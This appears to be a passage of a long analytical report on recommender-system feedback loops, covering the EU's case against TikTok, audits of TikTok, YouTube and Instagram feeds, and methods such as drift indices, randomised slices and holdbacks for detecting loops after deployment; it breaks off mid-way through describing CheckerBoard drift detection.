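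Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the Commission's investigators examined roughly 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. They deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. Officials cited "what I eat in a day" clips and "SkinnyTok", a trend that promotes thinness, as examples. They argued that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition, especially to young and vulnerable people. One official spoke of chains of "hundreds or even thousands" of similar videos.

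If this is right, the harm comes from the sequence of videos, and reviewing them one at a time could not find it. Finishing one "what I eat in a day" clip reveals almost nothing about a viewer, but finishing the three-hundredth in a month may reveal a good deal, and the app logs both in the same way. Because the videos chosen were lawful, better enforcement of TikTok's rules would not have been enough to solve the problem.

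The investigators also had TikTok's internal documents and data. They spent two and a half years developing their methods, which they are keeping secret so that platforms cannot game the tests. One official told reporters that the testing did not require the exact algorithm. That is plausible, because investigators can use a test account to see how a feed responds to viewing without knowing the algorithm. But outsiders cannot easily judge the result while the methods are secret. At the 400 videos a day typical for users of the Chinese platform described earlier, 20,000 videos amount to 50 days of one person's feed. The total matters less than how many feeds the videos came from, how investigators selected them, and what comparable users saw.

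The evidence appears strongest that users' responses shape what they are shown next. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, TikTok acknowledged in its 2025 risk assessment that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what users see, and that repeated viewing may affect wellbeing even when the videos follow its rules. The claim that this exposure harms users relies more on expert judgement, at least in what the Commission has made public. The Commission has not published a comparison of users' mental health under two versions of the feed. TikTok's holdback might have allowed such a comparison if the company had recorded the right outcomes.

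The public findings also don't establish how much of the narrowing comes from retraining. A model that never changed could still recommend more dieting videos as a user's viewing history filled up with them. This feature loop, described in the earlier classification, is enough to produce a rabbit hole. With retraining, a model can also learn from millions of such histories that dieting videos keep a certain kind of viewer watching, and then recommend them sooner to similar users.

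### Why "not interested" might stop working

The Commission judged three of TikTok's safeguards ineffective. Officials told reporters that the company's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to diversify the feed, do not work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. According to the press release, the last problem occurs because the algorithm puts users' viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content".

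The worked example can reproduce this pattern. After 20 updates, sad videos make up 44% of the vulnerable group's feed. If a user in the group presses "not interested" and the system halves the odds of showing another sad video, sad videos fall to 28% of that user's feed. If the user keeps finishing 60% of the sad videos that still appear, four more updates bring the share back to 44%. Although the button worked as designed, the user would reasonably conclude within a week that it did nothing. A full refresh would delay the climb for longer but not prevent it.

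A simpler possible explanation is that the button affects only one creator or sound, or a narrower topic than the user had in mind. In that case, TikTok could fix the problem by applying each press more broadly. If viewing time is the cause, each press needs a lasting effect that later viewing cannot cancel.

Someone who presses "not interested" on a dieting video and then watches the next one to the end has given the system two conflicting signals, and there is disagreement about which to trust. People often keep watching things they wish they could stop watching, and a deliberate press is some evidence of this, though an engineer could argue that the viewing reflects the real preference. Viewing times are also far more plentiful than presses, so a model that simply fits all the data will tend to give more weight to viewing.

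TikTok disputes the Commission's account. Its spokesperson said the statements "distort our platform's architecture", and that the company has a strong record of protecting users and gives them "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could help to settle the disagreement by publishing how the share of similar videos changes in the days and weeks after users press the button, compared with comparable users who don't.

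TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. There is no fixed deadline. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but Ströbele Romero reports that the Commission is more interested in getting the problem fixed than in imposing a penalty, and that its past fines have been well below the maximum. These findings are the third set against TikTok in 2026. In February, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covered the recommender and features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. The July findings concerned the protection of minors.

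### The duties to assess and reduce risk

The case rests on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. These articles apply to very large platforms, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these companies to diligently assess "systemic risks", including serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and to consider how the design of their recommender systems influences those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures.

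A company can breach these duties without injuring any particular person, so the Commission can act on weaker causal evidence than a court would need to hold TikTok responsible for one person's illness. The Commission has to establish that TikTok's assessment was inadequate or its safeguards fell short, and both are easier to examine than the mental state of millions of users.

The timing of the duties suits a feedback loop less well. Platforms must assess the risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on them, but a loop can strengthen without any launch. In the faster version of the worked example, an assessment before deployment would find nothing unusual. Sad videos would dominate the vulnerable group's feed within a month, and the next annual assessment could be eleven months away. The regular tests of TikTok's algorithm that the Commission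 requested would help if they follow feeds over time.

Isola examined how TikTok had assessed the risk in 2025. TikTok calls repeated exposure to similar videos "Concentrated Content". It groups this with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges in a category called "Online Engagement Risks", and rates the category as a whole. It rated severity "Medium-High" and probability "Likely", and judged the risk remaining after its safeguards to be "Medium". Because the whole category gets one rating, it could stay at "Medium" if repeated exposure got worse while dangerous challenges became rarer.

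A more basic problem is that the evidence behind the "Medium" rating includes how many videos TikTok removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges, while the dispersion system deals with videos that comply with the rules. Isola points out that removal figures therefore don't show whether a user still receives a fifth video on the same theme. The rating uses these figures as a proxy for safety, but they can improve while repetition gets worse.

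TikTok's report also measures its user controls by how many people use them, not by whether they work. Someone who refreshes the feed every month because the effect keeps wearing off would count as a user every month. The report gives no limit on how much repetition the dispersion system allows, so an outsider cannot check whether the system met its own target. TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

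Isola takes effectiveness under Article 35 to mean reducing how often, and for how long, users receive successive recommendations that are harmful because they repeat. This is a demanding test, but a platform could measure most of what it requires from its own logs once it had decided which themes to track. Deciding which themes are harmful when repeated, and for whom, is harder. Ten cooking videos in a row are presumably fine for most people but might not be for someone with an eating disorder.

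### Taking engagement out of the ranking

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences and to stop using viewing time to choose recommendations. This would go further than Facebook's cuts to reaction weights, because viewing time is the main signal on a video feed, while the angry emoji was a minor one on Facebook.

Ranking by likes instead of completions would probably slow a loop more than stop it. Suppose the vulnerable group liked 6% of sad videos and 5% of everything else. The ratio is again 1.2, so each update would raise the odds by as much as in the original example. But likes are rarer than completions, and a system using only one user's data would need about 19 times as many views to distinguish 6% from 5% as to distinguish 60% from 50%. At eight sad videos a day, that would take more than seven months instead of nearly two weeks, though pooling data across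 users would again shorten the delay.

Stated preferences can break the loop more completely if they aren't responses to particular recommendations. When a user picks "cooking" and "football" from a menu, earlier recommendations have influenced those choices only indirectly. If the app asks "Would you like more of this?" after a video it selected, the app's selection again determines which questions the user answers. Even so, few people state their preferences, and a teenager who is unhappy with their body might well choose "weight loss" from the menu.

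The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying "solely" on engagement signals to recommend content to children, according to Martin. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision. *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which recommender systems "must drop implicit engagement signals for minors".

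A platform could satisfy a ban on relying "solely" on engagement by giving watch time 99% of the weight and a child's chosen topics 1%, which would hardly change the feedback loop. A ban on implicit signals would remove watch time but might leave likes, which users give deliberately. In its TikTok findings, the Commission treats likes as part of the same problem.

Platforms already have a general duty to protect minors under Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. Galissaire (2026) explains in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* that the Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how to meet this duty, including by adapting recommender systems. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the KIDS Act would be, and it would apply directly in every member state. Dreyer notes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the act deals almost entirely with the design of services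 rather than their content. That focus suits a harm that comes from seeing lawful videos repeatedly.

The draft would also set blunter limits on exposure. Children would need to be 15 to open their own account on a social network or video platform. Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, limited to one hour a day. Younger children could use only specially protected versions of video platforms through a parent's account, with recommendations and search switched off. A time limit reduces the number of videos a child sees but not the share on any one theme, so a one-hour feed could still become very narrow. Switching off recommendations removes the loop, but the child also loses any benefit the recommendations would have provided.

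Smalley (2026) reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* that the KIDS Act needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. A companion proposal, the Digital Fairness Act, followed in November and covers consumers more generally. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the two drafts are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Before the second draft appeared, Isola expected it to require effective controls for switching off autoplay and infinite scroll. Such controls could improve the system's data as well as protect users. Without autoplay, a person has to choose each video before the system can count it as watched, so a view would be better evidence of what they wanted to see.

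## Audits with test accounts and real viewing histories

Independent researchers have published their testing methods, unlike the European Commission, which is keeping its methods for testing TikTok secret. The researchers cannot see a platform's model or logs, so they study its recommendations in three main ways. Some run scripted accounts, often called sock puppets, which give the system a chosen signal and record what it recommends. Others recruit real people who let a browser extension record their viewing. A third design, the counterfactual bot, copies a real person's viewing history and then follows a fixed rule, such as always playing the top recommendation.

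Much of this work grew out of a dispute about whether YouTube led people towards political extremism. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote borderline content less often. The main studies used data from 2020 to 2023, so they can't settle what happened before that change, and they are too old to describe YouTube today.

### Scripts that accept every recommendation

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 scripted accounts. Each was trained on 100 political videos from one of five groups, ranging from very left to very right, and watched each video for 30 seconds. Each account then recorded its YouTube homepage and played successive "up next" recommendations to a depth of 20 videos.

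Homepage recommendations clearly reflected the videos an account was trained on. An account trained on very right-wing videos had a 65.5% chance that its first recommendation was also very right-wing. For accounts trained on very left-wing videos, the chance of a very left-wing first recommendation was 58%. There was weaker evidence that following the trail of recommendations led to more extreme videos. Very right-wing recommendations became 37% more common by the end of the trail for the very right-wing accounts, but very left-wing recommendations did not keep increasing for the very left-wing accounts. The average score of the very right-wing videos that accounts watched rose from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale that ends at 1. That average includes only videos scoring at least 0.6, which limited how much it could change.

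Haroon and colleagues also checked recommendations against lists of conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share fell. About 36% of accounts encountered at least one, which is consistent with the low rate per step, since a 2% chance at each of 20 steps would expose about a third of accounts. The lists were broad and had categories for socialist and religious conservative channels as well as QAnon and white-identitarian ones.

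*YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the audit, concluded that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version reports no meaningful increase in ideological extremity but still reports the narrower finding about problematic channels.

Neither version is evidence about retraining, because the share of problematic channels doubled within ten videos on a single trail. The scripts also accepted every recommendation, a limitation Haroon and colleagues acknowledge.

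### What real viewers watched

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022), Chen, Nyhan and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 US adults between July and December 2020, including the recommendations that appeared beside each video. Most participants had answered questions in 2018 about sexism and race, so the researchers could compare their viewing with their earlier attitudes.

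Only 6% of participants watched anything from a channel the researchers classed as extremist, and 15% watched a channel they classed as "alternative", meaning its hosts present discredited views as marginalised ones. On extremist channels, 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of viewing time. About 85% of views of extremist channels and 93% of views of alternative ones came from people who subscribed to at least one channel of the same type. Roughly half of all views of both types followed a visit to another website.

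Chen and colleagues counted a "rabbit hole" whenever someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. These events made up 0.01% of video visits and involved 3% of participants.

This definition probably misses part of any feedback loop. Someone who followed a recommendation in 2018, liked the channel and subscribed would count as an existing enthusiast in 2020. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound and note that susceptible people may have been radicalised before the 2019 changes. In Dartmouth's *Subscriptions Drive Views of Extremist Videos on YouTube* (2023), co-author Brendan Nyhan also complained that YouTube was hosting these videos for free and "funneling" them to subscribers.

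Time spent on alternative channels was strongly linked to participants' earlier attitudes. The study's statistical model predicts 0.4 minutes a week for an otherwise typical participant with the lowest hostile sexism score and 383 minutes for one with the highest. Viewing time was therefore a signal of an attitude that YouTube presumably does not record. The study can't establish whether the signal had always been this strong or had become so through years of recommendations.

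### Bots that copy a person and then stop choosing

Scripts lack a realistic user, and real histories lack a comparison with what the same user would have watched under other conditions. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply both. From the browsing records of nearly 88,000 people they selected 125 viewing histories, most of them from heavy viewers of far-right channels. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2024.)

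Hosseinmardi and colleagues had four bots watch the same 60 videos as a real person. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one played the top sidebar recommendation, one played a random sidebar recommendation, and one played a random homepage recommendation. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for centrists and widest for people who watched the most far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender had, if anything, a moderating influence.

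That is good evidence that YouTube was not pulling these users further right over the course of 60 videos than they would otherwise have gone. It is weaker evidence about how they came to like far-right videos. The design treats the difference between a person's viewing and the bots' viewing as the person's own preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference.

A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube responded to a change of interests. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos essentially disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage after 90. When the bots started with 120 far-right videos instead of 30, the homepage took longer to adjust, but the sidebar did not.

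The researchers compressed several months of viewing into two or three days to make the experiments feasible. They doubt this changed the results much, but it left little time for a slow feedback loop to develop. Even a longer run would have missed most of the effect of retraining because all the bots shared one model, as in an ordinary A/B test.

### The amplification paradox

Audits with scripted accounts found that recommendations led towards fringe content, while studies of real viewing histories suggested that recommendations were not what drove people to watch it. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) showed how both findings could be true. It simulated 600 users and 600 items on five political topics, from far left to far right. The most extreme items appealed strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. At each step,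 the system offered 20 items that similar users had consumed.

When a simulated user started with one far-right item and then picked at random, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in 20 steps. Far-right items made up 12.5% of the catalogue, so the recommendations were roughly proportional at first but ended up over-representing them by about a third. When users picked according to their tastes, the recommender led them to consume less extreme content on average than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue.

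Suppose a list of 20 videos contains three extreme ones. A script that picks at random chooses an extreme video 15% of the time. A person who is ten times as likely to choose any given ordinary video as any given extreme one chooses an extreme video less than 2% of the time. An audit using the script would therefore greatly exaggerate how much extreme content this person watches.

For a person with the opposite taste, the figure is 64%. The script understates the problem in this case, and an average across all users would hide it because such people are rare. The benchmark might not reveal it either. If an eighth of the catalogue were extreme, this person would choose an extreme video 59% of the time without a recommender, so the feed would seem to amplify very little. Comparing a feed with what people would choose themselves is reasonable if they choose what is good for them, but it works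 poorly for someone with an eating disorder who would pick dieting videos from any list.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues offer their model as a possible explanation. They tested it with one set of parameters and assumed that recommendations do not change anyone's tastes. The model also fits YouTube's website better than a full-screen feed such as TikTok, Reels or Shorts, where viewers do not choose from a list of 20 videos and mainly decide how soon to leave each video.

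### TikTok and YouTube Shorts since 2025

The best recent design applies the logic of counterfactual bots to TikTok's mobile app. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to clone an account by creating a new one and sending TikTok the same record of activity from it. Because clones start with identical histories, researchers can treat them differently and attribute any later differences between their feeds, beyond those due to chance, to the treatment.

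Each run began with an account that searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For the next 200 videos, some clones of the account skipped everything, while others watched each video on the topic and then pressed "not interested". Both responses reduced the topic's share of the feed, and pressing the button usually reduced it more. For the last 200 videos, some of the clones went back to watching the topic without pressing the button. Many of their feeds filled with it again, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting.

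This complicates the Commission's claim that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of users' stated choices. The clones that pressed the button had watched the video first, and the press still generally outweighed the viewing. But the typical user of the Chinese platform described earlier gets 200 videos in about half a day, so the test can't rule out that the button loses its effect over weeks. The relapse fits the worked example, in which renewed viewing rebuilds what a press removed.

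Searching alone may change the feed much less. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, ran 36 accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026 the accounts scrolled, searched for terms such as "restrictive diets" and "casino" in the local language, and scrolled again. Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful. After the searches, the share of harmful content in the feed was within a few percentage points of its earlier level.

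Saffari and Pierri's results may differ from those for Kaplan and colleagues' accounts because of watch time. When their script scrolled, it moved on after a second or less, so it gave the feed little sign of interest. The topics also differed, and their audit used TikTok's website instead of the app.

The harm rates depend on labels from a language model, whose agreement with native speakers was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model classed 48.6% of the videos shown to 19-year-old Italian accounts as harmful during an earlier period of scrolling without searches, compared with about 23% in France. Sexually suggestive videos were the largest category and accounted for most of the gap with France, so the Italian figure does not mean that half the feed was about self-harm or dieting. Saffari and Pierri treat their results as an upper bound on what the algorithm can serve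 under simple rules, not as an estimate of what real users see.

Audits have produced conflicting evidence on whether TikTok protects younger users. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found minimal differences between youth and adult accounts in a preliminary test with over 7,000 videos. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) found that accounts for 13-year-olds encountered harmful videos more often than accounts for 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

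The topic also affects how a feed develops. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts for up to 15 days after a day of searches. Each account had an assigned interest and watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that a language model classified as matching it. TikTok personalised strongly for cooking and US politics, but steered accounts interested in vaccines or climate change towards neutral material. A platform-wide average could therefore miss a loop that affects only some topics.

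There is less evidence on YouTube Shorts. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, varied how long simulated viewers watched and tracked how far recommendations moved from the original topic. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) ran a similar test of topic and emotion. Both studies concern the relevance or tone of videos more than harm. On harm, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* cites an earlier study of ten accounts that looked for misogynist, racist and anti-LGBTQ videos. Such videos made up 61.5% of what the accounts saw on Shorts and 34.7% on TikTok.

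### Two small tests of Instagram

In November 2026, the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism, reported tests with several new Instagram accounts (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds*). Testers searched for content about Jewish people and watched a series of antisemitic videos. In less than an hour, nearly every post on one account's home feed was antisemitic.

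Harrison Dupré, a reporter at the news site Futurism, then tried it with one new account, searching for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi", and published the result as *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account, Searched for Some Innocuous Terms* (2026). Antisemitic posts reached the home feed within 20 minutes and filled it within an hour, although the account had liked and followed nothing.

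The signal was less innocuous than the headline suggests, because the reporter did more than search for "synagogue". Hateful posts appeared among the first results, and the reporter opened some of them and scrolled through accounts that shared such material. That is still a weak signal, since a curious or appalled person might do the same. A second account that opened only the posts about Jewish culture would have been a useful comparison.

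Meta replied that creating an account to engage with particular content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". It also said that the Nexus report contained inaccuracies, and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had remained consistent since 2025. The objection to test accounts is fair if someone uses these tests to estimate how many people receive such a feed. It is less convincing as a defence of the system, which responded to the accounts' behaviour without information about the motive. Both tests are best read as small demonstrations that the system can produce such a feed.

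| Test | Accounts | Signal | Duration | Harmful content | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, TikTok | 15 runs, six new accounts each | 25 videos from a search, then watching the topic | Three phases of 200 videos | Not measured | Clones treated differently |
| Saffari and Pierri, TikTok | 36 | Searches for harmful topics | Five days per country | 35–56% of search results; feed almost unchanged | Same accounts before the search |
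| Pecher and colleagues, TikTok | 68 | Searches, then watching, liking and bookmarking | 10 or 16 days | Not measured | Other topics, including cooking |
| Nexus Project, Instagram | Several | Searches, then watching antisemitic videos | Under an hour | Nearly every post on one home feed | None reported |
| Harrison Dupré, Instagram | 1 | Searches, then opening some hateful posts | An hour | Whole feed, by the reporter's account | None |

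### Separating one feed from the whole system

A feed can narrow without any retraining, so a change within an hour is evidence only that the system personalises from a weak signal, though that can be dangerous for the person receiving the feed. To find out whether retraining has strengthened the signal for everyone, auditors have to repeat the test with new accounts over a long period and check whether the same 25 videos change a new account's feed more than before.

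For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), researchers created 21 TikTok accounts a week for 27 weeks and completed 323 runs. Most accounts watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos on the first day, then whatever TikTok recommended for the next six. Within a run, political content jumped straight after the first day and then declined, so individual feeds partly damped the effect of the initial viewing. Political content still stayed above the level in accounts that had skipped the political videos.

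From week to week the trend went the other way. Accounts created later in the campaign received more content that matched their assigned party, even though the videos used to train them came from the same creators throughout. Retraining could have caused this, but so could a growing supply of partisan videos, more polarised behaviour by real users as the election approached, or a change in what those creators posted. Ibrahim and colleagues say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. Running cooking accounts alongside the political ones, as Pecher and colleagues did, would have helped to separate a general increase in personalisation from one specific to politics.

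Scripted accounts have no moods, so audits that use them cannot establish that anyone was harmed. Researchers have to study people for that, and exposure does not always have the expected effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports experiments on YouTube-style recommendations in which brief exposure to one-sided videos did little to polarise participants. Political attitudes may be harder to shift than mood, and a short experiment can't reproduce months of nightly viewing.

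Recording real viewing alongside repeated surveys is more promising. Chen and colleagues asked about sexism and racial resentment again in 2020, and the answers correlated with those from 2018 at 0.79 for sexism and 0.92 for racial resentment. Researchers could use the same browser extension with monthly questions about mood and sleep to test whether finishing a certain kind of video was becoming a better predictor of distress. They would need random assignment to determine whether the videos caused the distress.

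## Detecting the loop after deployment

Outside auditors can watch a feed change, but a platform is better placed to find out why. It holds every user's viewing record, and it can choose some recommendations at random, keep a group of users on an old version of the recommender, or ask people how they feel. Routine monitoring often relies on a drift alarm, which requires fewer resources. It compares recent data with older data and warns engineers when the difference passes a threshold.

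### How a drift alarm can miss the change

One common alarm uses the population stability index. An engineer sorts the data into categories, takes each category's old share *q* and new share *p*, and adds up (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*) over the categories. The index is 0 if the shares haven't changed. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a change is very slight below 0.1, minor between 0.1 and 0.2, and significant above 0.2.

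In the faster version of the worked example, 20 updates raise the share of sad videos in the vulnerable group's feed from 2% to 44%, while the share in other feeds stays at 2%. The group makes up a tenth of users, so the share across the whole app rises from 2% to 6.2%. Sad videos contribute 0.042 × ln(3.1), or about 0.048, to the index, and all other videos contribute about 0.002. The total is about 0.05, so an alarm set at 0.1 does not go off.

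The index first passes 0.1 at the 26th update, when sad videos already fill 70% of the group's feed. It never reaches 0.2, because it would be only 0.18 even if the group saw nothing but sad videos. An index computed for the group alone would pass 0.1 at the ninth update and reach 1.5 by the 20th.

Pooling has greatly understated drift in real data too. *REDNET-ML* (2026) describes a system that predicts harmful algal blooms along the coast of Oman and compares its risk scores for 2025 with those for 2017 to 2024. The drift index ranged from 1.4 to 5.2 at individual plants but could be as low as 0.79 when the plants were pooled, which was still high enough to trigger an alarm.

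The index also depends on which periods are compared. If the invented app updates daily, the index for day 20 is 0.05 when compared with launch, 0.015 when compared with day 13, and less than 0.001 when compared with day 19. An alarm that always compares this week with last week might never sound. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) argues that apparent drift is partly a product of how engineers divide the data, and that they can rarely check whether an alarm was right.

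A lower threshold would catch the change sooner. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives standard errors for the index, which let engineers use a statistical test instead of a fixed threshold. But *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) discusses how very large samples make tiny changes detectable. With a million independent views a day, chance alone would produce an index of about 0.000002, and a test that sensitive would also flag ordinary shifts in viewing during school holidays and football finals.

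Even a correct alarm can lead to the wrong response. Many systems react to drift by retraining or resetting the model on recent data. If retraining drives the loop, this response could speed it up.

### Following the link to a measured outcome

The platform cannot calculate an index for the vulnerable group unless it knows who belongs to it. In the worked example, the group is the people who will later report lasting low mood, so the platform has to ask users about their mood. Suppose it surveys a random 5,000 users each month and links their answers to what they watched beforehand. About 500 will be in the group. Assuming each user sees 400 videos a day, after 20 updates people in the group see about 176 sad videos a day and the others see eight. The platform can track the association by measuring the chance that a finished sad video came from someone in low mood, which rises from 11.8%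 to 74.5%.

Some people won't answer the survey. If users in low mood are half as likely to respond as others, the survey will underestimate the chance, giving about 6% at launch and 59% after 20 updates, but the rise will still be obvious. The rise would be harder to see if people became less likely to answer as their mood got worse, because the survey would then miss more of the group each month.

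A platform can get some warning without a survey by counting the users whose feeds have become dominated by one theme. In the invented app, nobody's feed is more than a quarter sad videos until the 16th update, when a tenth of all users pass that level at once. Real users would differ from the start and pass it at different times. The count doesn't show whether users are unhappy or just keen on a theme such as cooking, but the platform can run it on thousands of themes a day and use the results to help decide whom to survey next.

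### Comparing ordinary traffic with a randomised slice

A strong association in ordinary traffic may reflect what the system shows people, how they respond, or both. Choosing a small fraction of recommendations at random, such as 1%, separates the two, because sad videos then make up the same share of those recommendations for every user, whatever the model predicts about that user.

After 20 updates, the vulnerable group accounts for 74.5% of the sad videos finished in ordinary traffic. In the slice, the figure is 11.8%, the same as at launch. Users' responses to sad videos therefore have not changed, and the change in exposure accounts for the whole rise.

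Suppose that people's tastes have shifted and the group finishes 70% of sad videos instead of 60%. The figure for the slice rises to 13.5%. In ordinary traffic it rises only from 74.5% to 77.3%, and an analyst would probably attribute that to the same process that had already raised it to 74.5%.

A rise from 11.8% to 13.5% is small, and comparing completion rates directly makes it easier to detect. With 5,000 surveyed users who each see four random videos a day, two weeks of data would include about 560 sad videos shown to the group. That is enough to measure the group's completion rate to within about four percentage points, and so to clearly distinguish 60% from 70%.

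Completion rates also help distinguish a change in the audience from a change in tastes. If half of the users outside the group left the app, the figure for the slice would rise from 11.8% to 21% even though nobody's tastes had changed, but the completion rates would stay at 60% and 50%.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *When Category Means Move* (2026), using KuaiRand, a public set of short-video logs. In some requests, the system had replaced one recommended video with another drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The study covered 17 days in 2022 and kept only the 12,472 users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both ordinary and randomized traffic. On average, users watched 34% of a video in ordinary traffic and 13% of a randomly inserted one.

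About 73% of the typical gap between the two came from people watching the same videos for longer in ordinary traffic. The other 27% came from ordinary traffic having a different mix of videos within each category. The longer viewing may largely reflect good matching of videos to people, but a video's position in the list, which the logs do not record, could also contribute. Zhang and colleagues stress that their breakdown is descriptive, not causal.

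They also tested whether a statistical adjustment to ordinary logs could do the same job. Subtracting each user's average viewing removed only 21% of the error in comparisons among the 38 categories. Corrections learned from nine days of random insertions did better, leaving an average error of 0.025 over the next eight days, compared with 0.053 for a single correction applied to every category. Readings from a slice can therefore stay useful for at least a week, though a fast loop would outdate them sooner.

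Recommending some videos at random can reduce viewing time and expose people to harmful videos. If people watch random videos for 60% less time, as in KuaiRand, making 1% of recommendations random would reduce viewing by roughly 0.6%. The platform behind KuaiRand filtered spam out of its random pool, and another platform could exclude dangerous content in the same way, but the random recommendations would then provide no evidence about the excluded videos.

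A slice also cannot establish whether sad videos lower people's mood, since everyone in it receives them at the same rate. It reflects any lasting effects of months of earlier recommendations on users, and can reveal a change in their tastes but not its cause.

### What a long holdback adds

Suppose the group's completion rate in the slice rises to 70% during a hard winter. Either the loop or the winter may have strengthened people's taste for sad videos. A holdback can help distinguish these explanations. If the tastes of people in the holdback changed just as much, the winter is the better explanation.

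The holdback needs its own model and data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the leakage between two versions that learn from each other's users "symbiosis bias". Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe a related problem at the games platform Roblox. A new version tested on a small share of users relies on data shaped by the existing system, so the test often underestimates the new version's performance.

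Freezing the holdback's model at launch prevents most of this leakage, but the model then learns nothing from responses to new videos, and its users may watch less for that reason alone. The platform could instead retrain the model only on responses to randomly chosen recommendations, although it would then have far less data.

A frozen model can still narrow a feed as viewing histories grow, so the holdback also helps separate the effects of retraining from those of growing histories. The table assumes a holdback with a frozen model, growing histories and its own randomised slice. "Association" means the chance that a finished sad video came from the group.

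| Association in ordinary traffic | Main system's slice | Holdback | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | No change | No change | Retraining has redirected exposure |
| Rises | No change | Rises about as much | Growing histories have redirected exposure, and retraining adds little |
| Rises | Group finishes more sad videos | No change | Retraining has redirected exposure and probably changed tastes |
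| Rises | Group finishes more sad videos | Same change in its slice | An outside event, or something both versions share, has changed tastes |
| Rises | Association rises but completion rates do not | No change | Users outside the group have left the main system |
| Falls, while everyone sees more sad videos | No change | Everyone sees more sad videos here too | Creators are supplying more of them |

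Real data will often fit two rows at once, and none of the rows is evidence of injury. To get that evidence, the platform has to compare the rates of reported low mood in the holdback and the main system. If the videos follow people's moods without affecting them, the two rates should match. The ethical objections to TikTok's holdback apply to any long holdback, and they are stronger once early results suggest that one version is harming people.

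### CheckerBoard detection

A more active approach is to alter the predictions and look for an effect on later data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) introduced CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, the first detector built specifically for drift that a model causes. It handles models that sort cases into two classes, such as a lender's model that predicts whether applicants will repay. If approving one kind of applicant encourages similar people to apply, the model's predictions change the data it later receives.

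The method has three stages:

1. Forced predictions replace the model's own. The method divides one feature, such as income, into ranges and predicts "repay" and "default" for alternate ranges, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, it swaps the two labels.
2. For each trial, the method compares the first cases with the last ones. It records how the density of correctly predicted cases changed between the two windows, and does the same for wrongly predicted cases.
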